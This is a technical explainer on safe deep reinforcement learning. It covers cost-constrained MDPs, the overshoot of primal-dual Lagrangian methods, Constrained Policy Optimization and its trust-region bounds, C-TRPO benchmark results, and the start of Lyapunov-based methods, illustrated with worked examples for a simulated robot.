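# Safe training in deep reinforcement learning: trust regions, Lyapunov functions, interior-point methods, and the problem of exploration

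## Learning by trial and error under a safety limit

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how agents can learn by trial and error while keeping the harm they do below a stated limit. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and picks actions, such as a robot, a car's control software, or a program that runs part of a power grid. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to pick the actions. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, called the cost, which rises when something bad happens, and a limit on how much cost is acceptable.

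Most of reinforcement learning's famous successes took place in simulators, where a crash does no damage. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected training to move into the real world as researchers met problems they could not simulate well enough, especially those involving people. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product. If it is free to try anything, it may damage itself or the plant, or injure workers nearby.

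### A robot that learns by trying

Point is the simplest robot in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues released. It moves on a flat floor, with one motor for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Its task is to reach one marked goal after another for 1,000 steps. Circles on the floor mark hazards that Point can drive through, and the straight line to a goal often crosses them.

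At each step Point reads its sensors (the state, s) and sends a command to its motors (the action, a). Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights, θ. Point earns small rewards for progress towards the goal and a large one for arriving. An episode is one run from the start to the time limit.

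The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Point's actions are partly random, and Safety Gym reshuffles the hazards at the start of every episode, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs. J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π, the average over all those runs.

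Three more quantities measure how good a situation or an action is. The value V(s) is the return Point can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that. The advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose a hazard lies between Point and the goal, and V(s) = 10. If turning left now would lead to an expected return of 12, its advantage is +2, and if reversing would lead to 7, its advantage is −3.

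The policy gradient turns these numbers into learning. It is the direction in which to nudge the weights θ so that the expected return rises fastest, and an algorithm can estimate it from recorded episodes alone, with no knowledge of the robot's physics:

∇J_r = E[ Σₜ (G − bₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Here G is the total for the whole episode and bₜ is a baseline, an estimate of that total made before the action. Actions become more likely if the episode's total exceeds the baseline and less likely if it falls below. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same formula holds when G is any bounded quantity computable from an episode. For safety, G can therefore be the episode's total cost, or 1 if the robot hit something and 0 if it did not. Practical algorithms usually replace G − bₜ with an estimate of the advantage, which is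 less noisy but can be biased.

The last piece of notation is the state distribution, the share of its time that a policy spends in each state. With discounting, it is

ρ_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π).

If Point always passes hazards on the left, its data cover the left side of hazards well and the right side hardly at all. Changing the policy changes the state distribution, so data from the old policy predict the new policy's cost only imperfectly. Every method that tries to keep training safe has to deal with this problem.

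### A separate budget for harm

One way to make Point avoid hazards is to subtract a penalty from its reward for each step it spends inside one. Ray and colleagues explain that this works badly because nobody can tell in advance what size of penalty will keep the time spent in hazards acceptable. The robot learns to cut through hazards if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large. Even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not limit how much time the robot spends in hazards during training.

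The alternative is to keep the cost apart from the reward. In Safety Gym the cost c is 1 for each step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. J_c(π) is the expected total cost of an episode, just as J_r(π) is the expected return. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the problem

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost budget. A policy is feasible if its true expected cost is within the budget.

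Theory papers mostly use the discounted sum of costs and benchmarks mostly report the plain sum, so the same number can stand for very different amounts of safety. Suppose Point spends one step in forty inside a hazard. Over 1,000 steps, its plain total is 25, but its discounted total with γ = 0.99 is about 2.5.

A CMDP also takes the cost function as given. If the designer forgets to penalise some kind of damage, a feasible policy may cause a lot of it. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that this moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that a rule such as "do not strike a human" carries over from task to task better than a reward does, and that people can teach a cost function by example, as they can a reward function.

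The limit applies to the average cost over episodes, so a policy can meet it even if some episodes far exceed it. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) imagine a policy with a budget of 25 that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100, four times the budget, in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget. Tetteh and Fleming also found this pattern in trained robots. On the Point task with hazards, they ran final policies for 100 episodes each and averaged the results over three training runs. Policies from Constrained Policy Optimization, a trust-region method, had a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139. These policies also did poorly at the task, with a return of 2.9. Three other algorithms had returns of about 25, but their mean costs were 47 to 52, about double the budget.

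### Three demands that go by the same name

People who call a method "safe" may mean different things. Training produces a sequence of policies, π₀, π₁, …, π_K.

| Demand | Condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe final policy | J_c(π_K) ≤ d | Any amount of harm before the final policy |
| Safe during training | J_c(π_k) ≤ d for every k | Individual bad episodes |
| No single unsafe event | c(sₜ, aₜ) = 0 at every step, with probability one | No unsafe step at all |

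A robot that trains in a simulator may need only a safe final policy. Achiam and colleagues' factory arm must also be safe during training, because it learns next to people. Most methods in this field try to meet this requirement, exactly or approximately.

Some applications need a stronger safety guarantee. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, point out that landing a plane safely 99% of the time is not good enough, and that a car that stays in its lane "on average" could still cause a catastrophe. They require each episode's total cost to stay within the budget with probability one, which is much stronger than a limit on the mean but still permits some unsafe steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven safety conditions, including limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state.

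A limit on expected cost can also limit the probability of any unsafe step, if the budget is tiny. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. So if Point stays within an undiscounted budget of 0.01, it has at most a 1% chance of touching a hazard in an episode. With a budget of 25, the inequality gives no information. A tiny budget can also exclude policies that meet the probability limit. For example, a policy that enters a hazard in only 1% of episodes but gets stuck there for 500 steps each time meets a 1% limit on the chance of contact. Its expected cost is 5, which is 500 times the budget of 0.01. Mestres and colleagues make the general point that a limit on expected cost can imply a limit on collision probability without being equivalent to it.

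To measure safety over a whole training run, Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost in the run divided by the number of steps. Its strength is that it counts everything that happened, but they acknowledge that it can hide policies that exceed the budget. For example, a run that alternates between policies costing 0 and policies costing 50 has the same cost rate as a run that stays at 25. With a budget of 25, half the policies in the alternating run are infeasible.

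### The default method, and why it overshoots

Most practitioners start with the primal-dual method, also known as the Lagrangian method. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, call it a "workhorse baseline". It folds the limit into the objective:

L(π, ν) = J_r(π) − ν (J_c(π) − d).

The multiplier ν is a penalty per unit of cost, and it is never negative. Unlike a fixed penalty, it changes as training goes on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint. Each round of training has the same steps. The robot runs its current policy for some episodes and the algorithm estimates J_c. Then the algorithm changes the price:

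ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_c − d)).

The algorithm raises the penalty weight ν if the cost was over the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost was under. The step size α sets how fast ν changes. Finally, the algorithm takes a policy-gradient step using the combined advantage A_r − νA_c, which favors actions whose reward advantage exceeds ν times their cost advantage.

This method is popular largely because it requires only a small change to an ordinary training program. Its weakness is that the penalty weight ν responds only to violations that have already happened. An example with invented numbers for Point shows the effect. Suppose that d = 25, α = 0.025, and the first policy is cautious, with a cost of 15. Suppose also that when ν = 0, each policy update raises the expected cost by 20, because the quickest routes run through hazards. If ν = 1 exactly cancels this increase and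 ν = 2 reverses it, the cost changes by 20 × (1 − ν) each round.

| Update | Cost of current policy | New multiplier ν | Cost of next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | max(0, 0 − 0.25) = 0 | 15 + 20 = 35 |
| 2 | 35 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 35 + 15 = 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.25 + 0.625 = 0.875 | 50 + 2.5 = 52.5 |
| 4 | 52.5 | 0.875 + 0.6875 = 1.5625 | 52.5 − 11.25 = 41.25 |

The penalty weight rises at every update after the first violation, but the cost still climbs to more than twice the limit. The cost starts to fall only at the fourth update, when the weight passes 1. The fifth update raises the weight to 1.97 and brings the cost down to about 22, which is within the limit. The weight is now far too high, so the cost drops to 4 and then to zero while the weight slowly comes down. After ten updates, the cost has risen sharply again, to about 38.

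Stooke and colleagues explain the cycle with control theory. The multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and this tends to oscillate when used alone. In their experiments, the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Likewise, in the invented example, the multiplier peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. Raising α made the swings in their experiments smaller and faster, but eventually hurt the return because the penalty jumped between extremes. They then added one term for the size of the current violation and another for how quickly the cost is rising. This damped most of the oscillation, and the second term could slow the cost's rise before it reached the limit.

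The problem persists. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised difficulty even with a single multiplier, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to reduce it. According to Stooke and colleagues, proofs that the method converges have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, but a slow multiplier leaves time for many infeasible policies.

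Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, show that most of the method's guarantees let errors cancel out, so that a very cautious policy in one episode makes up for a dangerous one in another. The guarantee then applies to a mixture, a policy drawn at random from all those that training produced. In the Point example, the first ten policies have an average cost of 24.5, so their mixture is within budget even though four of the ten exceed it. Müller and colleagues observe that driving with extra care today does not undo yesterday's crash into a wall. They therefore add up only the violations, with no credit for caution, and prove that a modified primal-dual algorithm keeps this total growing more slowly than the number of episodes. This is an improvement, but the proof covers small problems with finite sets of states and actions, and it still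 allows some violations during training.

### Two meanings of "safe exploration"

An agent explores when it takes actions that do not currently look best, in order to learn about its environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that this can be dangerous because the agent does not understand the consequences of such actions well.

Many researchers use "safe exploration" to mean avoiding harm while learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines it as minimising the undesirable behaviour or harm that arises from the learning process, which is the same as requiring safety during training. On its own, this requirement is easy to satisfy. If Point starts outside every hazard and never moves, it does no harm, but it also never learns to reach a goal.

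The other meaning is gathering information deliberately while staying within safe limits. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) requires the constraint to hold throughout learning, but also has the robot seek out the data it needs. According to the paper, the best policy may lie outside the set of policies that the learner can show to be feasible at the start, so the learner must collect data that enlarge this set.

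The two meanings correspond to different ways of exploring. In undirected exploration, new behaviour comes only from random variation in the policy's actions. Point usually steers left around a hazard, but sometimes twitches to the right and learns from the result. These random twitches rarely produce a new route. If passing on the right takes 30 steps of steering, and Point has an independent one-half chance of picking the correct command at each step, it will complete the manoeuvre about once in a billion tries.

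Active exploration chooses behaviour that will yield data to reduce epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from lack of data. If Point has never driven on the right-hand side of the room, its predictions there are poor, and a few careful trips would improve them. More trips would not remove the randomness of a wheel that occasionally slips, so active exploration does not target that kind of uncertainty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that an agent exploring this way could do more damage by consistently following a bad plan than by acting randomly. ActSafe therefore searches only among policies that it can already show to be feasible.

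Trust-region, Lyapunov and interior-point methods aim to keep training safe by restricting each change to the policy, and they generally leave exploration to the policy's own randomness. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) propose a rival algorithm named SOOPER. They acknowledge that these optimisation-based methods scale well, but object that the methods "often overlook the exploration aspect of learning". As a result, they argue, such methods often cannot guarantee finding the best safe policy without assumptions about the states in which episodes begin.

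## Trust regions: limiting how far each update can move

The primal-dual method overshoots because it raises the penalty only after a policy has exceeded the budget. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) estimates a new policy's cost before the robot runs it, and restricts each update to policies whose estimated cost is within the budget. Achiam and colleagues presented it in 2017 as the first general-purpose algorithm to guarantee "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration".

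"Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO) argues for its method by pointing to the limits of the alternatives. Primal-dual methods guaranteed a feasible policy only at the end of training. One earlier method could push a policy back towards safety but could not stop it from becoming unsafe. Another, unlike CPO, worked only if the constraints were linear in the policy's weights, which rules out neural networks.

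A new policy's cost is unknown until the policy runs. Testing each candidate on the robot would measure its cost, but an infeasible candidate could cause damage during the test. CPO therefore uses a surrogate, which estimates the new policy's cost from data collected by the current policy. The 2017 paper's main result is a proof that bounds the error of this estimate.

### How old data can judge a new policy

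Let π be the policy that collected the data and π′ a candidate to replace it. The derivation starts from an exact identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_c(s, a) ], with s from ρ_π′ and a from π′.

A_c, the old policy's cost advantage, is the average of c + γV_c(s′) − V_c(s) over the next state s′. If we discount these terms and add them up along an episode of the new policy, the values after the first cancel in pairs, leaving the episode's total discounted cost minus V_c(s₀), the old policy's expected cost from the same starting state. The factor 1/(1 − γ) converts an average over the state distribution into a discounted sum over steps.

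Almost everything in this identity is available from old data. The algorithm knows both policies, so it can give each recorded action the weight π′(a|s)/π(a|s) to make up for the new policy choosing it more or less often. The missing piece is the new policy's state distribution, ρ_π′. The surrogate uses the old policy's distribution, ρ_π, in its place:

surrogate cost = J_c(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A_c(s, a) ], with s from ρ_π and a from π′.

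Suppose that when Point faces a hazard, it drives straight 40% of the time and turns 60% of the time. The cost advantage is +3 for driving straight and −2 for turning. These average to zero under the current policy, as a policy's own advantages always do. A candidate policy drives straight 45% of the time, so its average advantage in these states is 0.45 × 3 − 0.55 × 2 = 0.25. If Point spends 2% of its time facing hazards, and the candidate behaves as before everywhere else, the surrogate predicts a rise in cost of 0.02 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 0.5 at γ = 0.99. But driving straight more often may lead Point to face hazards more often. If the share of time it spends facing them rises to 2.2%, the true increase is 0.55.

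The error is therefore the shift in the state distribution, multiplied by the average advantage in the states where the shift occurs. Let ε be the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. The error is then at most

ε/(1 − γ) · Σₛ |ρ_π′(s) − ρ_π(s)|.

Achiam and colleagues' new result limits the shift itself:

Σₛ |ρ_π′(s) − ρ_π(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · E[ TV(s) ], with s from ρ_π.

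TV(s) is the total variation between the two policies in state s, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. In the example it is 0.05. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because one changed action can alter every state that follows. Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest policy change in any state, which is hard to measure. This one uses the average change over the states the old policy visits, which an algorithm can estimate from its data.

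Together, these steps give the policy difference bound:

J_c(π′) ≤ surrogate cost + 2γε/(1 − γ)² · E[ TV(s) ].

The same argument with the sign reversed gives a lower limit on the new policy's return. The error term is zero when the two policies are identical. As the policies get closer, the limit on the error shrinks faster than the limit on the shift, because ε also depends on how much the policy changes. Halving the change in action probabilities halves both ε and the limit on the shift, so the limit on the error falls to a quarter, while the predicted change in cost only halves. For small enough steps, the predicted change is therefore larger than the error.

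### The update

The bound suggests a very cautious algorithm in which each update maximises the lower limit on the return among policies whose upper limit on cost is within the budget. If the initial policy is feasible, every later one is too, and the return never falls. An allowed choice always exists because the current policy meets the condition. But when γ is close to 1, the error term is so large that the policy would barely move.

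CPO drops the error term and limits the size of the step instead:

maximise E[ A_r(s, a) ], with s from ρ_πₖ and a from π,
subject to surrogate cost ≤ d and average KL(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are the same. The policies within δ of the current one form the trust region. Achiam and colleagues took the trust region from Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a 2015 algorithm without safety limits. TRPO uses small steps to avoid the sudden collapses in performance that bad updates cause in neural networks.

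Their experiments used δ = 0.01. For a policy that draws a motor command from a bell curve of fixed width, this allows the average command to shift by up to about 0.14 standard deviations per update. In one update, Point could make its turns slightly sharper but could not switch to a different route.

Replacing the error term with a trust region allows larger steps but weakens the guarantee. The cautious algorithm would keep every policy feasible. CPO keeps only the surrogate within the budget, so the true cost can exceed the budget by up to the surrogate's error.

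### What the guarantee is worth

To put a number on that excess, Achiam and colleagues use a standard inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). With an average KL of at most δ, the bound becomes

J_c(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)².

If δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the new policy's choices add one unit of expected future cost in the worst state, and the permitted excess is 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. But if the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, even for a robot that is in danger at every step, so the formula doesn't rule out any possible total. At γ = 0.995, the value in the 2017 experiments, the permitted excess is about 5,600 and the maximum possible total is 200. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 at γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 would require a δ about two million times smaller.

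The same problem affects trust-region methods without safety limits. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that TRPO's theory only justifies updates that keep the new policy within a total variation distance of (1 − γ)/(8γ) from the old one in every state. At γ = 0.99, this limit is about 0.0013, so Point could raise its chance of driving straight from 40% to at most 40.13%. At γ = 1, the limit is zero, so the policy cannot change.

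In practice, trust-region algorithms work best with discount factors near 1, where the theory justifies almost no movement. Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, trace the mismatch to one of the two factors of 1/(1 − γ), which allows for the possibility that one changed action affects the whole discounted future. In many environments, the effect of an action fades. They therefore replace the factor with a coefficient that depends on how quickly the state under the new policy stops depending on the starting state. In a two-state environment where the influence of the starting state halves at each step, the coefficient is at most about 2, compared with 100 for the original factor at γ = 0.99. The permitted excess in the example falls from 1,400 to about 28. A learner cannot use this coefficient directly, because it depends on how the environment responds to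 a policy that has not yet run.

The original bound is loose for other reasons too. It allows for the whole shift in the state distribution to fall on the states where it does most harm. It also treats ε as given, although a small update usually makes ε small. But ε can be large even after a small update, because it is a maximum over all states and the trust region limits only the average change. A policy could change drastically in a state the robot has rarely visited, with little effect on the average KL.

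The guarantee therefore gives a factory very little numerical assurance. It does show that the excess shrinks to zero as the trust region shrinks, and that errors don't accumulate over many updates, because each update starts from a fresh measurement of the current policy's cost. Both results assume that these measurements are exact. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a later variant, acknowledges that its own bounds and CPO's both leave out the errors from estimating costs and advantages with a limited number of episodes.

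### The practical algorithm

Each round starts with a batch of data, 50,000 or 100,000 steps in the 2017 experiments. Neural networks estimate the reward and cost advantages from it. CPO then solves a simplified version of the update. Writing x for the change in the policy's weights, it solves

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The vectors g and b are the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, and c is the current cost minus the budget. Both surrogates become linear approximations. The KL limit becomes quadratic because KL is at its minimum of zero when the weights don't change. The matrix H describes how quickly KL grows in each direction. The allowed steps form an ellipsoid around the current weights, and the cost limit may exclude part of it.

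The problem has as many unknowns as the network has weights, but its dual has only two, λ and ν. The variable λ is a price on moving away from the current policy, and ν is a price on cost. Once CPO has found them, the step is

x = (1/λ) H⁻¹(g − νb).

For a single cost limit, a formula gives both Lagrange multipliers. One of them, ν, plays the same role as the penalty weight in the primal-dual method, but CPO computes it from scratch at every update, so it reflects the predicted effect of the coming step rather than past violations.

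For example, suppose a policy has only two weights, the budget is 25, the current cost is 23, g = (1, 0), b = (20, 10), H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.02, so the trust region is a circle of radius 0.2. Without a cost limit, the best step is (0.2, 0), which would raise the predicted cost to 27. CPO computes λ = 2.5 and ν = 0.03 and takes the step (0.16, −0.12). This brings the predicted cost to 25, and the predicted return still rises by 80% as much as it would without the limit.

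Real networks are much bigger. The 2017 policy for a four-legged robot had about 4,500 weights, so H would have about 20 million entries. CPO avoids building or inverting this matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H. Because the straight-line and quadratic approximations are also inexact, a line search then checks the proposed step against the surrogate cost and the KL limit, and shortens it until it satisfies both.

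Sometimes no step in the trust region is good enough. If the current cost in the example were 30, the best available step would lower the predicted cost only to about 25.5. In such cases CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that reduces the cost fastest:

x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b.

The robot has already run an infeasible policy by the time this recovery step is needed, and the next policy may be infeasible too. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, write that the errors that lead to such steps come from sampling, the linear and quadratic approximations, and conjugate gradients. They add that recovery wastes data and does not always work well.

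Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin to allow for these errors. Their cost-shaping method adds to the true cost the estimated probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. A small neural network learns to predict this probability throughout training. CPO then limits the sum of the two, which is never less than the true cost. Shaping also gives earlier warning, because a robot heading for a hazard starts to incur cost before it arrives. But the predictor learns only from experience, so it offers the least protection at the start of training.

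### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running along a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow strip through the middle. There are no walls, so only the cost keeps the robot inside. In Gather, the robot earns 10 points for each apple it picks up and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They tested a point mass and a four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a simple humanoid only on Circle. The cost limits were 5 or 10 in Circle and 0.1 or 0.2 bombs per episode in Gather.

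Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with TRPO, which ignores the cost, and with a primal-dual method. The primal-dual method used the same trust-region steps as CPO, so the only important difference between the two was how each set the weight on the cost. Every method was run with 5 random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the other bodies.

TRPO broke the limits, which confirmed that they conflicted with the reward. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and held it there, almost exactly for the point mass. The primal-dual method usually ended with a feasible policy but broke the limit during training. In Ant-Circle it looked safe until about the 350th update, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the penalty could adjust. Starting with a very high penalty of 1,000 kept the point mass within the limit but could badly reduce its return. CPO enforced the limits better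 than the primal-dual method and generally earned a similar return.

Another test replaced the limit with a fixed penalty. In Ant-Circle, a penalty weight of 1 produced policies with high rewards and very high costs. With a weight of 5, the ant kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward, so any useful weight would have to lie between the two.

These results supported the basic idea, but they are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Except in Point-Gather, the main plots show the shaped cost, which is the cost CPO limited. The true cost was no higher, but the plots do not show how much harm the robots did. The plots also average over several runs, so some runs may have exceeded the limit even when the average did not. In a separate comparison that used the true cost, CPO nearly satisfied the limits without shaping, and shaping corrected almost all of the remaining error.

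CPO also needed some tuning. For the ant and the humanoid, one standard way of estimating the cost advantages greatly exaggerated the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues chose a better setting by trying three values. Such a search is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot it could involve unsafe training.

### Changing the step or the shape of the region

Several later methods keep the trust region but compute the step differently. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) first takes the best step for reward, then moves to the nearest policy that meets the approximate cost limit. Yang and colleagues reported 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods, although Zhang and colleagues judged that the method did not consistently beat CPO. Zhang and colleagues' own algorithm, FOCOPS, uses a formula to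 calculate the ideal new action probabilities, then trains the network to match them, which avoids both conjugate gradients and CPO's quadratic approximation. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) also combines projection with ordinary gradient steps. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) instead limits the average cost of the worst episodes, assuming that total costs follow a bell curve.

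A more fundamental change is to alter the shape of the trust region. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, observe that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it. They blame noisy cost estimates, and the fact that the limit has no influence on an update until the policy is already close to it. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, measures the distance between policies in a way that takes the remaining budget into account:

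D(π, πₖ) = KL(π, πₖ) + βΨ(A), where Ψ(A) = A − (m − A) log(m/(m − A)).

Here m is the margin (the budget minus the current policy's cost), and A is the surrogate's predicted rise in cost. C-TRPO treats the distance as infinite if A would use up the margin. The new trust region, D ≤ δ, therefore contains only policies whose predicted cost is within the budget, so C-TRPO needs no separate cost limit. The constant β sets the strength of this effect, and as it approaches zero, the update approaches CPO's.

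With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, the largest rise in cost that the region allows depends on the margin as follows:

| Margin left in the budget | Largest predicted rise in one update |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 |

The policy thus slows its approach long before it reaches the limit. It can still move freely in directions that leave the cost unchanged, so updates tend to run alongside the limit. Interior-point methods add log barriers to the objective, whereas the extra term here affects only the size and direction of each step, so the best feasible policy stays the same.

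C-TRPO would never violate the limit if it started from a feasible policy and could calculate the exact distance, but that distance depends on the new policy's true cost, which the learner does not know. Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised version, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, is safe and converges to the best feasible policy. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, with a policy class flexible enough to represent any behaviour. It also assumes that every policy has some chance of visiting every state, which removes much of the exploration problem.

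The practical algorithm can still leave the feasible set. It then takes recovery steps like CPO's, but in the experiments it continued them until the cost fell to 80% of the budget, which kept it from hovering at the limit.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with five seeds. Their main safety measure, cost regret, adds up only the violations during training, much like the measure Müller and colleagues used. The first four tasks in the table reward running and penalise excessive speed, and the others involve steering around a course or reaching goals.

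| Task | Cost regret: CPO | Cost regret: C-TRPO | Return: CPO | Return: C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,324 | 244 | 3,107 | 3,099 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,142 | 105 | 2,824 | 2,834 |
| Hopper | 3,568 | 1,056 | 1,696 | 1,669 |
| Humanoid | 117 | 186 | 5,570 | 5,513 |
| RacecarCircle | 2,247 | 1,466 | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| PointGoal | 2,532 | 2,460 | 20.4 | 20.9 |
| PointPush | 2,701 | 2,626 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
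| CarButton | 6,067 | 6,300 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

C-TRPO had 70% to 91% less cost regret than CPO on three of the four running tasks, with almost no loss of return. On Humanoid, both methods had low regret and the difference was within the uncertainty. The longer recovery phase does not explain the improvement, because C-TRPO without it still had less regret overall than CPO with it.

The gains mostly disappeared on the other tasks. Regret fell by a third on RacecarCircle but hardly changed on PointGoal, PointPush and CarButton. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) found a similar split in separate runs with a budget of 25. C-TRPO's final cost was within the budget on all five running tasks but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, reaching about 35 on CarButton.

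A likely reason is that cost is harder to predict in navigation. A robot's speed changes smoothly with its actions, whereas contact with a hazard depends on the layout and can result from a small change in steering. The reshaped region excludes only policies whose surrogate cost is too high. Milosevic and colleagues found that C-TRPO's results depended closely on the accuracy of its cost estimates. When they added noise to those estimates on the Ant task, cost regret rose with the noise.

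## Lyapunov functions: turning one overall limit into a rule for each state

CPO and C-TRPO predict a new policy's cost from the states that the old policy visited, so their predictions can be wrong when the new policy visits different states. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) instead gives the learner a rule for every state. Any policy that obeys the rule in every state has an expected total cost within the budget, whichever states it visits.

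The budget covers a whole episode, but a policy picks one action at a time, and whether an action is acceptable depends on how much cost will follow. A crude solution is to divide the budget equally among the steps. With a budget of 5 collisions and a limit of 200 steps, each step could have an expected cost of at most 0.025, so a robot could never take a step with more than a 2.5% chance of hitting an obstacle, even though the budget allows five collisions per episode. When Chow and colleagues tested this method, its policies stayed within the budget but were barely better than the cautious ones it started from.

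A Lyapunov function divides the budget less rigidly. Engineers have long used such functions to show that a physical system will come to rest, by showing that a quantity like energy keeps falling. In the 2018 method, L(s) is the cost allowed from state s onward, and it decreases as the episode goes on.

### Why the rule works

L is never negative, and it is zero once the episode is over. It has to meet two conditions:

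L(s) ≥ E[ c(s, a) + L(s′) ] in every state s, with a from π,
L(s₀) ≤ d.

The first condition, the rule for each state, requires the allowance to cover the expected cost of the current step plus the allowance needed at the next state, s′. The second condition keeps the allowance at the starting state, s₀, within the budget.

The proof that such a policy is feasible takes only a few lines. Apply the rule at s₀, then at s₁, and so on to the end of the episode at step T:

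L(s₀) ≥ E[c₀ + L(s₁)] ≥ E[c₀ + c₁ + L(s₂)] ≥ … ≥ E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T₋₁ + L(s_T)].

Since L(s_T) = 0, the last expression is the policy's expected total cost. Therefore J_c(π) ≤ L(s₀) ≤ d. With discounting, the same proof works if γ multiplies L(s′) in the rule.

The new policy does not have to be close to an old one. The proof has no error term like CPO's, because the rule holds in every state. But someone has to find a suitable L and enforce the rule everywhere.

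Chow and colleagues build L from a baseline policy, π_B, that is already known to be feasible. The simplest L is the baseline's own expected future cost, V_c(s). It meets the rule with equality, and its value at the starting state is within the budget because the baseline is feasible. But a policy that obeys the rule with this L can't have a higher expected future cost than the baseline from any state. If the baseline is very cautious, the robot has to stay that cautious, no matter how much of the budget is unused.

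### Spending the unused budget

To make use of the leftover budget, Chow and colleagues add an auxiliary cost, ε(s), which is a fictitious charge for each visit to state s. L(s) becomes the baseline's expected total of real and fictitious costs from s onwards. The baseline never actually incurs the fictitious part, so it obeys the rule with ε(s) to spare. A new policy can use this slack:

Σₐ (π(a|s) − π_B(a|s)) Q_L(s, a) ≤ ε(s).

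Q_L(s, a) is the cost of the current step plus the expected value of L at the next state. The new policy's choices in state s may add at most ε(s) to the expected future cost.

The total slack has to fit within the unused budget. If N(s) is the expected number of times the baseline visits s in an episode, the limit is

Σₛ N(s) ε(s) ≤ d − J_c(π_B).

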